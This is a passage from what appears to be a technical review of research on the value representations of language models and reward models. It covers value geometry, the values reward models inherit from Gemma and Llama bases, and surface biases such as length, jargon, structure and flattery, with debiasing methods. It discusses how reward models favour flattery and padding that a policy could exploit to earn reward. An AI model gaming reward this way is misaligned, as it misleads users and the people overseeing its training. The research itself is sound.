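| | Model's own graph: predicted to change | Model's own graph: not predicted | Schwartz graph: predicted to change | Schwartz graph: not predicted |
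|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, new roles | 69% | 56% | 51% | 60% |
| Gemma, amplified features | 57% | 51% | 43% | 53% |
| Llama, new roles | 57% | 47% | 45% | 50% |
| Llama, amplified features | 74% | 46% | 49% | 55% |

In every row, values that the Schwartz graph linked to the changed value were less likely to change than unlinked values. Kang and colleagues conclude that the models' values are structured differently from people's. But the Schwartz graph is GPT-4o's reading of the theory, and they didn't fit a graph to human answers. A graph fitted to human answers might also predict people's values better than GPT-4o's graph does. The count of changed values ignores the direction of change, so it can't show whether opposing values moved apart.

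In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) use a Q-sort, a method in which people rank statements by priority, with a fixed number of places at each level. Thirty-five people living in 22 countries sorted 140 moral statements into nine columns, with eight statements in the top column and eight in the bottom. Twelve language models ranked the same statements, ten times at each of two randomness settings.

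The researchers reduced the people's sorts to three shared viewpoints, which they named empathic protection, civic decency, and liberty and accountability. They used each statement's place in the three viewpoints as its coordinates, then compared the distances between statements with the corresponding distances for each model. The rank correlations ranged from −0.04 to 0.18.

These low numbers partly reflect how the group built the two spaces. The human space comes from differences between people, while each model's space comes from differences between repeated runs of that model, which may be little more than noise. A model that gave the same ranking every time could not be scored, even if a person would have given the same ranking. Two Qwen models had no score for this reason.

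A simpler comparison avoids the problem by correlating a model's average ranking with the human viewpoint it matches best. Half of these correlations were below about 0.14 and the highest was 0.33, so the models' priorities did differ from people's in this task. However, rewording the instructions for GPT-5.1 changed its ranking so much that the old and new rankings correlated at only 0.10 at one setting and 0.30 at the other, and a ranking that unstable is poor evidence about any model's values.

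A much larger study, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), supports the finding that models' priorities are unusual. It placed 106 models and about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents in a space whose dimensions are ten of Schwartz's values. The models clustered tightly at or beyond the edge of the human range. Most models were further from the nearest country than any two countries were from each other.

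These studies don't directly contradict *Steering Geometry*, because all three score models' answers, whereas *Steering Geometry* computes its correlations from directions in a model's internal states. Someone who cares little for tradition can still understand that traditional people tend to value conformity. Likewise, a model could represent the relations between values much as people do and still give answers that few people would give. Kang's and Zheng's groups also tested models after instruction tuning or similar training, which weakened the circle in Qwen.

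### Learning values from human-like similarities

If a base model represents actions as people do, a reward model built on it might learn values from fewer labels. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) tested this idea with 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or refusing to pay a taxi driver after a ride.

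Two hundred people rated how similar the actions in each of 1,225 pairs were, from 0 to 100, and each pair got more than 20 ratings. Another 200 people rated the actions on ten qualities, including morality, fairness and honesty, with 20 people for each quality. The researchers also obtained similarities for the same pairs from language models. They define a model's representational alignment as the rank correlation between its similarities and people's. GPT-4 had the highest alignment, at 0.40, and two models tied for the lowest, at 0.06.

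Each learner used one set of similarities as a kernel and could not change it. It predicted the rating of a new action from the actions it had already tried:

$$\hat{y} = k_*^\top K^{-1} y$$

Here $y$ lists the known ratings, $K$ contains the similarities between the known actions, and $k_*$ contains their similarities to the new action. Suppose a learner is given a rating of 40 points below neutral for stealing a quarter and 30 points above neutral for paying for coffee, and the similarity it assigns to the two actions is zero. Its prediction for a new action is then a sum of the two ratings, each weighted by the similarity between the rated action and the new one.

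| Learner | Similarity of "refuse to pay the taxi" to stealing | Similarity to paying for coffee | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups actions by whether they cheat someone | 0.8 | 0.1 | −29 |
| Groups actions by whether they involve buying something | 0.1 | 0.8 | +20 |

The second learner would probably refuse to pay the driver and learn from the feedback that this was wrong, while the first would avoid refusing without having to try it. A reward model with a frozen base works in much the same way, because the base model's features determine its kernel.

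The main experiment was a bandit task in which each learner made 1,000 choices. Each time, it saw ten actions drawn at random from a set of 25, picked one, and received the human rating of that action with a little noise added. It favoured actions with high predicted ratings but sometimes tried ones whose ratings it was uncertain about. The learner then chose among the other 25 actions without feedback. Wynn and colleagues counted an action as bad if people had rated it below 50.

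The table compares a learner that used people's own similarities with one that treated two actions as similar if their descriptions had similar lengths.

| Quality | Source of similarities | Mean rating while learning | Bad actions while learning | Mean rating on new actions | Bad actions on new actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | People | 80 | 38 | 71 | 18 |
| | Length | 44 | 594 | 52 | 438 |
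| Fairness | People | 94 | 15 | 85 | 3 |
| | Length | 46 | 530 | 51 | 430 |
| Compassion | People | 67 | 57 | 58 | 410 |
| | Length | 38 | 650 | 40 | 562 |

Similarities from language models fell between these extremes. When the learner had to judge new actions by morality, models with more human-like similarities led to higher ratings (correlation 0.63) and fewer bad actions (correlation −0.69). For fairness, the correlations were 0.35 and −0.34. The relation reversed for difficulty, perhaps because how difficult an action is depends on the person doing it.

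The safety result was less consistent during learning. For morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, the learners with more human-like similarities took slightly more bad actions. Wynn and colleagues explain that these were mostly rated just below 50, and that the same learners took far fewer very bad actions.

Better language models might have better similarities of every kind, including human-like ones. To test the effect of human-likeness itself, the group gradually moved each model's similarities towards people's, and every model performed better. But people asked how similar two actions are may already be thinking about whether both are wrong. If so, their answers contain some of the moral judgements that the learner is supposed to discover.

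### Shared concepts before shared values

*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems and people need to share the concepts they use to understand the world before anyone can try to align their values. An earlier paper, *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), works through a case in which a missing concept leads to the wrong value.

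A woman wants coffee and much prefers a bakery to a fast-food shop. On one day she can reach the bakery from the street, and she goes there. On two other days she can reach it only by cutting through an unlocked building. She doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the fast-food shop.

Suppose an observer starts with four equally likely explanations and assumes that the person being observed picks her favourite place 90% of the time when she thinks she can reach both. The numbers are invented.

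| She prefers | She knows about the unlocked building | Probability of the three visits |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 |
| Bakery | No | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Fast food | Yes | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| Fast food | No | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

An observer who assumes that she knows about the building considers only the first and third rows, and calculates a 10% chance that she prefers the bakery (0.009 / 0.09). An observer who considers all four rows calculates an 83% chance (0.909 / 1.09).

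Rane and colleagues simulated cases like this in a small grid world. A learner that inferred only the reward was confidently wrong, while one that also inferred how the person saw the grid was right. When 100 people made the same judgements, their answers were much closer to the second learner's. The paper also gives a limit on how badly a policy can do because of such a mistake. The limit grows with $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, so it is 90 times the basic error at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 9,900 times at $\gamma = 0.99$.

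The case supports a slightly different conclusion from the one in the paper's title. The successful observer's picture of the city includes a route that the woman has missed, so it differs from hers. The observer only has to represent her picture alongside its own. Lang and Forré made a similar point about evaluators who misjudge what they see.

### Representing a value and being moved by it

A model's representation of a value may be accurate but have little effect on its output, and the steering experiments don't settle whether this is so. A model's answers changed when researchers pushed its internal state along a value direction. But Qwen's answers changed nearly as much when they used the optimised directions, which had almost none of the circle's structure. So the experiments don't show that the model normally bases its choices on the human-like directions.

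If a reward model has a linear read-out $w$, adding a value direction $v$ to its final internal state changes the score by $w \cdot v$. This change can be zero for all 20 values. If the state consists of 4,096 numbers, the 20 directions span at most 20 dimensions, so the score could depend entirely on the other dimensions, of which there are at least 4,076.

A reward that depends on the value directions could still penalise caring and concern and favour dominance, and the 190 similarities would be the same. The circle shows only which values belong together, so the labels have to determine which ones the reward favours.

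### Whether the circle is a fair standard

*Beyond Independent Labels* (2026), a paper on detecting values in text, cites broad support for the 19-value circle across cultures and evidence that people's values predict their behaviour. This evidence makes the circle a better standard than a list of values chosen by a few engineers. The result in *Steering Geometry* doesn't depend entirely on the circle, because Abootorabi and colleagues found a similar difference between methods when they used moral foundations theory instead. That theory groups moral concerns into two families and makes much coarser predictions.

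The circle places two values close together if people who rate one highly also tend to rate the other highly. But similarity between a model's internal directions can also reflect shared subject matter. Arguments for and against school uniforms both discuss rules, pupils and freedom, so a model might reasonably represent self-direction and conformity as closely related topics. It would then score worse when compared with the theoretical matrix. The matrix's exact predictions also assume that the values are evenly spaced around the circle, which does not follow from their order.

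The circle also covers what motivates people, good or bad, including power over others, pleasure and public image. Fairness and harm appear only as parts of broader values. Justice belongs to "universalism: concern", and "conformity: interpersonal" covers both harming people and merely upsetting them. People's direct judgements of how similar two moral cases are, like those Wynn and colleagues collected, would be a closer test of the concepts a reward model needs, provided they came from more than one country. Wynn's raters were English speakers in the United States.

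## What reward models inherit from their base language models

A base model has some representation of human values before reward training. Researchers can test how much of this survives in the reward model by training different base models on the same comparisons. If the comparisons alone determined the reward, the resulting reward models would be nearly identical.

### Replacing the output layer

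A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its layers turn a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ into an internal state $h_{x,y}$. The output layer multiplies this state by a table with one row for every token in the vocabulary, which gives the probability of each possible next token. In a reward model, a single row $u$ takes the place of the whole table:

$$r(x,y) = u\cdot h_{x,y}$$

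With a state of 2,000 numbers and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the old output layer has 200 million weights and the new one has 2,000. The rest of the network carries over from the language model. The new layer's weights start at random values, and training on comparisons adjusts them, usually along with the layers below.

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, trained reward models on 400,000 comparisons, starting from a small model in Google's Gemma family. When they froze the base model and trained only a small network on top, the reward model correctly predicted 63.8% of held-out choices. When they trained the base model too, it predicted 72.1%. Guessing gets 50%, so the frozen features alone gave about three-fifths of the fully trained model's improvement over guessing.

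Changing the base model has a cost. The effect of the internal state on the score depends on $u$, so the first updates push the states of chosen responses in a direction that is still random. This can damage features that the base model learned in pretraining. Yang and colleagues therefore kept the old output layer next to the new row and trained both at once:

$$\text{loss} = (1-\alpha)\,\text{loss}_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,\text{loss}_{\text{text}}$$

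The second term penalises the network if it loses the ability to generate text, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty. In the simplest version, the network must keep assigning a high probability to the chosen responses. Accuracy rose from 72.1% to 73.2% on held-out comparisons from the training collection, and from 73.4% to 79.8% on an unfamiliar set about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Preserving the base model's features seems to help most on comparisons unlike those in the training data.

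The choice of base model also affects accuracy. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, trained reward models from 40 chat models on the same data and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 comparisons. The best did up to 14% better than a model of similar size from Meta's Llama 3 family, the most common choice at the time. But every comparison in RewardBench has a right answer, so two reward models with the same accuracy could still differ on questions where people's values differ.

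### Scoring every one-word answer

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Brian Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used a method called exhaustive token search. They asked a reward model "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as the complete answer. This is certain to find the highest-scoring one-token answer because it tries them all.

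Several of the same researchers had introduced the method a year earlier in a study of ten open reward models. One developer had trained two of these models on the same comparisons, starting one from Gemma and the other from Llama. The Gemma model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama model to variations of "Freedom". Across all ten models, the choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variation in how much their token rankings differed.

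The earlier study also found that the wording of the question affected which words' scores varied most. When the question asked for the greatest thing, scores varied more among pleasant words than among unpleasant ones in eight of the ten models. When it asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed on average, although only five models individually showed the reversal. Similarly, people choosing between two holidays pay more attention to the attractions if asked which trip to take, and to the drawbacks if asked which to cancel. Evasive answers such as "impossible" scored well on both questions, so one ranking was not simply the reverse of the other.

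Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. After the researchers allowed for how pleasant each word was, this still held for eight models for the worst thing and five for the greatest, but only two for the best. A base model has to learn how often words occur to predict text, so the effect may be left over from pretraining. It could also come from the labels, if people like familiar words.

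The human ranking came from a website where 12,515 visitors had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and ideas. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between a reward model and the visitors was 0.29, which means that they put about 65% of pairs in the same order. Two reward models agreed on about 78%, so the models shared some of their departures from the human ranking. Visitors put "Universe" first, while its average rank among the models was 320th. "Black people" ranked about 203rd for visitors and 6,591st on average for the models, perhaps because training against harmful text had lowered the score of any mention of the group. Some disagreement is to be expected, because the visitors were not a representative sample, saw pictures and answered for themselves.

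### Agency and communion

Christian and colleagues turned rankings of words into a measure of values by using a dictionary that psychologists had compiled for two broad dimensions. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "love", "family" and "friendship". The researchers scored these words with ten leading reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. They used 54 differently worded prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

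On the positive prompts, the Llama models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma models did. Both differences reversed on the negative prompts. A model that gave the word "love" a high score regardless of the question would not show this reversal.

The group averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's $d$). If the values followed a bell curve, a random value from the higher group would exceed a random value from the lower group about 61% of the time.

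| Base model | Communion words in the top ten | Agency words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama | 3.7 | 2.3 |

These are averages, and the remaining tokens belong to neither list. Even the Llama models have more communion words than agency words among their top tokens, so they favour agency only in comparison with Gemma.

A second dictionary, based on moral foundations theory, gave less clear results. On positive prompts, the Llama models ranked authority and fairness words higher, while the Gemma models ranked care, loyalty and sanctity words higher. Only the difference for care words clearly reversed on negative prompts. The Llama models ranked authority words higher than the Gemma models did both as the best thing and as the worst, which looks more like a general bias towards those words than a preference for authority.

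The ten models also differ in size and training method, so the comparison alone can't show that the base models caused the difference. Three of the four Gemma models have 27 billion weights, whereas no Llama model has more than 8 billion. Several developers trained the ten models, using different methods.

### The reward implied by two language models

If the difference comes from the base models, it should be visible before any reward training. Christian and colleagues checked the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same prompts. They found the same split, including the reversal on negative prompts, in both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions, so instruction tuning cannot be its only source.

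They then expressed the difference between the two language models as a reward. In RLHF, engineers usually train a policy to earn a high reward without moving too far from the model it started as, $\pi_{\text{base}}$. The best policy under this trade-off, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, is

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

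Here $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the policy to its starting point, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it doesn't affect comparisons. Anyone with both models can therefore calculate which responses training must have rewarded. The reward calculated this way is called an implicit reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) used the idea to train language models on comparisons without a separate reward model.

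The formula works for almost any two language models, even if neither was trained from the other. For example, it can give the reward that would have turned Gemma into Llama. But the raw ratio can be huge for tokens that neither model would produce, so Christian and colleagues multiplied it by the average of the two models' probabilities for the token. The table uses invented probabilities and $\beta = 1$.

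| Answer | First model | Second model | Log ratio | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 20% | 60% | 1.10 | 0.44 |
| Love | 60% | 20% | −1.10 | −0.44 |
| A stray piece of code | 0.0000000001% | 0.0001% | 13.8 | 0.000007 |

To check the weighted score, the group trained a copy of Gemma to answer the positive prompts with one of ten words about authority, such as "duty" and "obedience". When they compared this copy with the original, using the prompt format from training, the ten words had the ten highest scores.

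They then compared the real Gemma 2 2B with Llama 3.2 3B on the "greatest thing ever" prompt. Of 85,517 tokens, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" second lowest, just above a pair of asterisks used for bold type. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion weights, and the gap generally grew with model size.

### How values could pass through a discarded layer

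The base model's probabilities for "Love" and "Freedom" come from its output layer, which engineers remove when they build a reward model. Any inherited preference must therefore pass through the internal states.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) show why this is plausible in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They compared explicit reward models, the usual kind, with language models trained so that their implicit reward was higher for the preferred response in each pair. Both kinds started from the same six language models and used the same loss and the same AI-labelled comparisons. The explicit models generally did better when the test responses were paraphrases or translations, but the implicit ones did as well or better on mathematics and code.

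Their analysis traces this to what each kind of model learns from a comparison. In an explicit model, raising the score of one response mostly raises the scores of other responses that produce similar internal states. In an implicit model, the effect depends more on the exact tokens, so raising the score of "The surgery went well" might leave the score of "The operation was a success" unchanged, or even lower it.

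Some researchers had suggested instead that an implicit reward model does worse because it has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle in which the answer is a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit models picked the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs but could not produce any correct routes themselves, so they did not need to be able to write correct answers to recognise them.

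An explicit reward model thus generalises from its labels to new answers using similarities that it largely inherits from the base model. Suppose raters often choose warm, encouraging answers, and no comparison sets love against freedom. If the base model represents "Love" as closer to those answers than "Freedom" is, training will raise the score of "Love" more. A base model with the opposite similarities would raise "Freedom" more from the same labels. This is only a possible mechanism, and Christian and colleagues say finding the real one will require studying the networks' internals.

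### Training from two bases on the same comparisons

The strongest evidence that the base model matters comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves. They started from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B and trained both with the same data and settings. They used low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. One dataset, Skywork, had about 77,000 comparisons, and each model went through it twice. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps and ranked that copy's entire vocabulary for the "greatest thing ever" prompt.

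The gap between the models was widest in the first saved copy and narrowed over the first four copies. By step 4,000, the models had trained on 64,000 comparisons (16 per step), less than one full pass through the data. The gap then stayed roughly constant for the rest of training, through the end of that pass and a second one.

As the gap narrowed, each model moved towards the other. The Gemma model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered them for "accuracy" and "decision". The labels therefore affected these values, but not enough to make the two models agree.

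The researchers also trained on samples of 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset, Unified Feedback. The source of the data made little difference, but more data reduced the gap. They estimate that mitigating the gap between Gemma and Llama takes about 100,000 comparisons or more. That estimate covers only two dimensions of value and two base models, and other inherited differences might take more.

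An exploratory test with Qwen2.5-3B shows that the figure does not hold for every base model. The Qwen reward model ranked communion words even more favourably than the Gemma one did. The gap between the Qwen model and the others did not narrow during training on Skywork and may have widened, and it remained after training on 106,000 comparisons from Unified Feedback.

The reward models that Yang and colleagues released still showed a large gap between their Gemma and Llama versions after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. Those models kept their original output layer during training, and the penalty that preserved their ability to generate text may also have preserved the base models' values. If so, engineers face a trade-off, because the same penalty improved accuracy on unfamiliar comparisons. But Yang's models also differed from Christian's in their data and other settings, so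 a fair test would require training matching pairs of models with and without the penalty.

### A similar pattern in policies

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, found that the base model also has a lasting effect on policies. They gave language models stories in which someone has to comment on a friend's work. For example, a speaker privately gives a friend's cake one star out of five, and the model chooses what the speaker would say from eight options, such as "amazing" and "not amazing". The researchers then fitted a formula from research on human politeness:

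$$U = \omega_{\text{inf}}U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}}U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pre}}U_{\text{pre}}$$

$U_{\text{inf}}$ is high if the listener can work out the speaker's real opinion, $U_{\text{soc}}$ if the remark makes the listener feel good, and $U_{\text{pre}}$ if it makes the speaker seem to have the priorities they want to project. The weights $\omega$ show how much each term counts in the model's choices.

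The group trained a Qwen and a Llama model with each combination of two feedback datasets and two training methods. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. The dataset moved them in the expected directions. For example, training on harmlessness data increased the weight on kindness. But the difference between Qwen and Llama mostly persisted. One method used the same separate reward model for both bases, so different reward models can't explain the persistent difference in those runs. Training lasted only one pass through the data, and longer training might have brought the models closer.

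Murthy's results also suggest caution about inferring a model's general values from how it ranks words. Qwen put more weight than Llama on being informative and generally less on making the listener feel good. In Christian's experiments, though, the Qwen reward model had the strongest preference for words about relationships. The two studies used different sizes of Qwen and different kinds of training, but a model's ranking of "love" may be a poor guide to how it weighs kindness against honesty.

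### Human values, weighted differently

The comparisons used to train reward models are mostly about which answer is better, and few bear directly on whether love matters more than freedom. Where the labels don't settle a question, the model's answer depends on its inductive bias, much of which comes from pretraining. This bias leads to recognisably human answers. Reward models rank words like "Love" and "Freedom" near the top and fragments of computer code near the bottom, although nothing in the Bradley–Terry formula favours such words over code.

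This partly supports Wentworth's hope that pretraining would supply human values. It better fits his later, narrower claim that networks will share the concepts people's values are about, but not necessarily the values themselves. Llama and Gemma both represent love and freedom well enough to rank them highly, but weight them differently. If every good predictor found the same human value concept, the choice of base model should matter less than it does. People also disagree about love and freedom, so neither weighting is clearly a mistake. But a developer who picks a base model for its accuracy also picks one of these weightings, probably without knowing it.

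One-word answers may exaggerate the difference. Reward models train on full responses, so a single word is an unusual input, and the labels have less influence there than on ordinary answers. The earlier study used a search algorithm to find high-scoring responses several tokens long. These showed similar patterns, but the study didn't test them formally. A better test would use pairs of full answers that people judge equally good, where one might advise a student to take a job abroad and the other to stay near her family. If reward models built on Llama and Gemma scored such pairs differently after identical training, the inherited weighting would matter for the kind of text policies produce.

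The controlled runs used only models with 2 to 3 billion weights. The implicit gap grows with model size, so larger base models might start further apart, but they might also learn more from each comparison. Christian and colleagues have not measured which effect is stronger.

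## Surface features in language reward models and the effect of optimisation

A reward model's score can depend on surface features of an answer, such as its length, its formatting or whether it flatters the user, as well as on values inherited from the base model. If the score rises with length itself, a policy can earn more reward by adding words without improving the answer.

### Changing one feature at a time

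In ordinary data, long answers also tend to contain more facts, so a correlation between length and score can't show which of the two the model rewards. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, avoided this problem by changing one feature of an answer at a time: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, vagueness or agreement with the user.

For each question, GPT-4o wrote an answer, rewrote it to strengthen one feature, and then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original answer, because rewriting can introduce other changes and both rewrites would have them.

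The study used 100 questions for each feature. Those for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares language models. The questions for agreement all contained an opinion, for example that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. Those for vagueness were research questions that needed a specific answer. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because these needed expert knowledge, but this meant the judges of those pairs knew the purpose of the study.

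The four reward models had 2 to 27 billion parameters and were all trained on the Skywork comparisons. The table shows how often they gave the higher score to the version with more of the feature.

| Feature | Reward models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Agreement | similar to people, slightly lower | about 50% |

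Reward models and people can have similar totals but still disagree about individual pairs. For the agreement feature, the reward models differed from the human majority on 40.6% of pairs, compared with 50% expected from random choices. They differed on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness but on only 12.6% for structure, and the average across features was 39.4%.

Some of this disagreement arises because the human majority is a noisy standard for length. The study's agreement rates imply that only about one in six length decisions was unanimous, compared with more than half for vagueness.

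Bharadwaj and colleagues also used three large commercial models as judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These models picked the more agreeable answer about 75–85% of the time, so their judgements on flattery differed more from people's than those of the much smaller reward models did.

### Bias in the labels and bias from training

Across the five features, the amount of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's, so the models tended to favour more of a feature and people slightly less. Squaring these correlations suggests that the features account for roughly 13% of the variation in the models' choices and 1% in people's.

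Part of the bias was already in the labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues checked 2,500 of the Skywork comparisons. When only one answer was structured, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Yet people chose the jargon version in only 20.9% of the altered pairs. One explanation is that, in real data, answers with jargon often show more knowledge as well. Raters choose them for the knowledge, but a model can learn to reward the jargon, just as an agent can learn to reach the wall when the coin is always beside it. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest another explanation, that raters notice a feature more when nothing else differs.

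Reward models' preference for longer answers is harder to attribute to the labels. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, report that chosen examples in the Skywork data average 623 tokens, including the prompt, while rejected ones average 707. An ordinary reward model they trained on this data still tended to give longer answers higher scores on the RM-Bench benchmark, with a correlation of 0.53. The bias may come from the base model. However, raters could still have chosen the longer answer in most pairs if a few very long rejected answers raised the rejected average.

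Comparing labels with models can also exaggerate how much bias training adds. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a model that exactly matched the 54.4% preference for jargon would give it a bonus of $\ln(0.544/0.456)$, or about 0.18 points. If two rewrites were otherwise equal, this bonus would make the jargon version win 100% of the time, even though the model had not amplified the bias in the labels. A policy trained to maximise the score would still use jargon whenever it could, because even a small bonus raises the score.

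Deliberately adding false labels to the training data is a cleaner way to test whether labels cause a bias. Li and colleagues added pairs of answers that differed only in formatting to a set of 71,600 comparisons. Pairs falsely labelled to favour bold text made up 0.7% of the training set, and pairs falsely labelled to favour lists made up 1.4%. An ordinary reward model trained on this data scored the bold version higher 89.0% of the time and the list version higher 92.5% of the time. A model trained without the planted pairs did so 49.0% and 52.5% of the time, so the planted labels caused the bias.

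This experiment is close to the test of Wentworth's argument in which researchers plant a mistake in 1% of the labels. The model did learn the mistake, but the mistake was unusually easy to learn because nothing except formatting could explain the planted labels. The experiment also used only one dataset size, so it can't show whether a model trained on fewer comparisons would have learned about quality first.

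### Pairs that the reward model ranks against their labels

Reward models don't fit all of their own training labels. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) compared two small reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant. One was trained on three general datasets, and the other on those datasets plus 160,800 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness released by the AI company Anthropic. Both models then scored these comparisons.

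GPT-4 Turbo separately assessed whether each response was helpful and harmless. In 73% of pairs it found no difference between the two responses, and the last column of the table excludes those pairs.

| Before training on these labels | After | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agrees with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the label | Matches | 48% | 86% |
| Contradicts it | Matches | 26% | 74% |
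| Contradicts it | Contradicts | 18% | 34% |
| Matches the label | Contradicts | 8% | 47% |

After training, the reward model still ranked 26% of the pairs against their labels. In the third row, GPT-4 Turbo also disagreed with the label about two-thirds of the time, so many of those labels may be wrong, and a network that learns consistent patterns first would be slow to fit them. But both models could also be making the same mistake if they were pretrained on similar text. In the last row, GPT-4 Turbo was almost evenly split, so its answers don't help much in deciding whether the labels or the reward model were wrong.

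Revel and colleagues also estimated how much each of 19 features affected the score when the others stayed the same. Scores from the second model ranged from −8.5 to 6.2. Training on the new labels raised the effect of harmlessness, a value the labels were meant to teach, from −0.85 to +2.09. It reduced the effect of eloquence, a surface feature, from 1.40 to 0.81.

The reward model remained somewhat sensitive to tone. When another language model reworded 1% of the pairs, the share it ranked in agreement with the labels fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features tested, only a change in how positive the text sounded had a significant effect. If the chosen response became less positive, the odds that the ranking would switch from right to wrong rose by 13%.

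In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models on the same Anthropic data. All scored below 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the models also received each response's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal and how closely it matched the prompt, the best score rose to 0.84. Predicting the labels better doesn't necessarily mean judging quality better, because length and refusals may help a model predict raters' habits.

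### Removing a known bias

One remedy is to add training pairs that contradict the bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues found comparisons in which neither answer had a given feature, then had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. These pairs teach the reward model that jargon, for example, doesn't make a worse answer preferable. With 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each feature, the model's average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench barely changed. Nearly all of the improvement came from jargon and vagueness. For structure, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, though this was within the margin of error. People also liked structured answers, so penalising structure could easily increase the model's disagreement with them.

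Li and colleagues' method, DIR, acts on the network's internal states instead. It uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing helps predict another. Suppose the longer answer comes first in half of all pairs. If the reward model scores the longer answer higher 50% of the time, knowing which answer is longer gives 0 bits of information about which one scores higher. At 75% it gives 0.19 bits, and at 100% it gives 1 bit.

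DIR tries to maximise

$$I(\text{preference};\ \text{prompt and answers}) - \lambda\, I(\text{preference};\ b)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, $b$ records whether the chosen answer is longer than the rejected one, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of removing the bias. Neither term is practical to calculate exactly, so the method uses approximations. For the first term, the approximation turns out to be the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The second requires another small network, and each round of training has four steps:

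1. The reward model reads both answers, and DIR subtracts the internal state for the rejected answer from the state for the chosen one. The result is $\Delta h$.
2. A small classifier trains to predict $b$ from $\Delta h$.
3. DIR compares the probability that the classifier gives to the correct $b$ with the probabilities it gives to the $b$ values of all $B$ pairs in the batch:

$$\hat{I} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_i\Big[\log q(b_i|\Delta h_i) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_j \log q(b_j|\Delta h_i)\Big]$$

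4. The reward model trains to reduce the Bradley–Terry loss plus $\lambda\hat{I}$.

Suppose the chosen answer is longer in half of the pairs in the batch. If the classifier always gives the correct $b$ a probability of 0.9, $\hat{I}$ is about 1.1. If it can only guess, $\hat{I}$ is 0. The reward model therefore has to rank the pairs correctly while making it hard for the classifier to predict which answer was longer. The score is computed from the same internal states, so it can't contain more information about length than they do.

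The next table compares an ordinary reward model with one trained by DIR. For the flattery test, Li and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to one answer in 40% of the training pairs, and in 70% of those pairs it was the chosen answer. In the test, they added the phrase to rejected answers.

| Test | Ordinary | DIR |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between length and score | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Accuracy when the worse answer opens with flattery | 82.6% | 88.6% |
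| How often the bold version wins | 89.0% | 51.2% |
| How often the list version wins | 92.5% | 52.0% |

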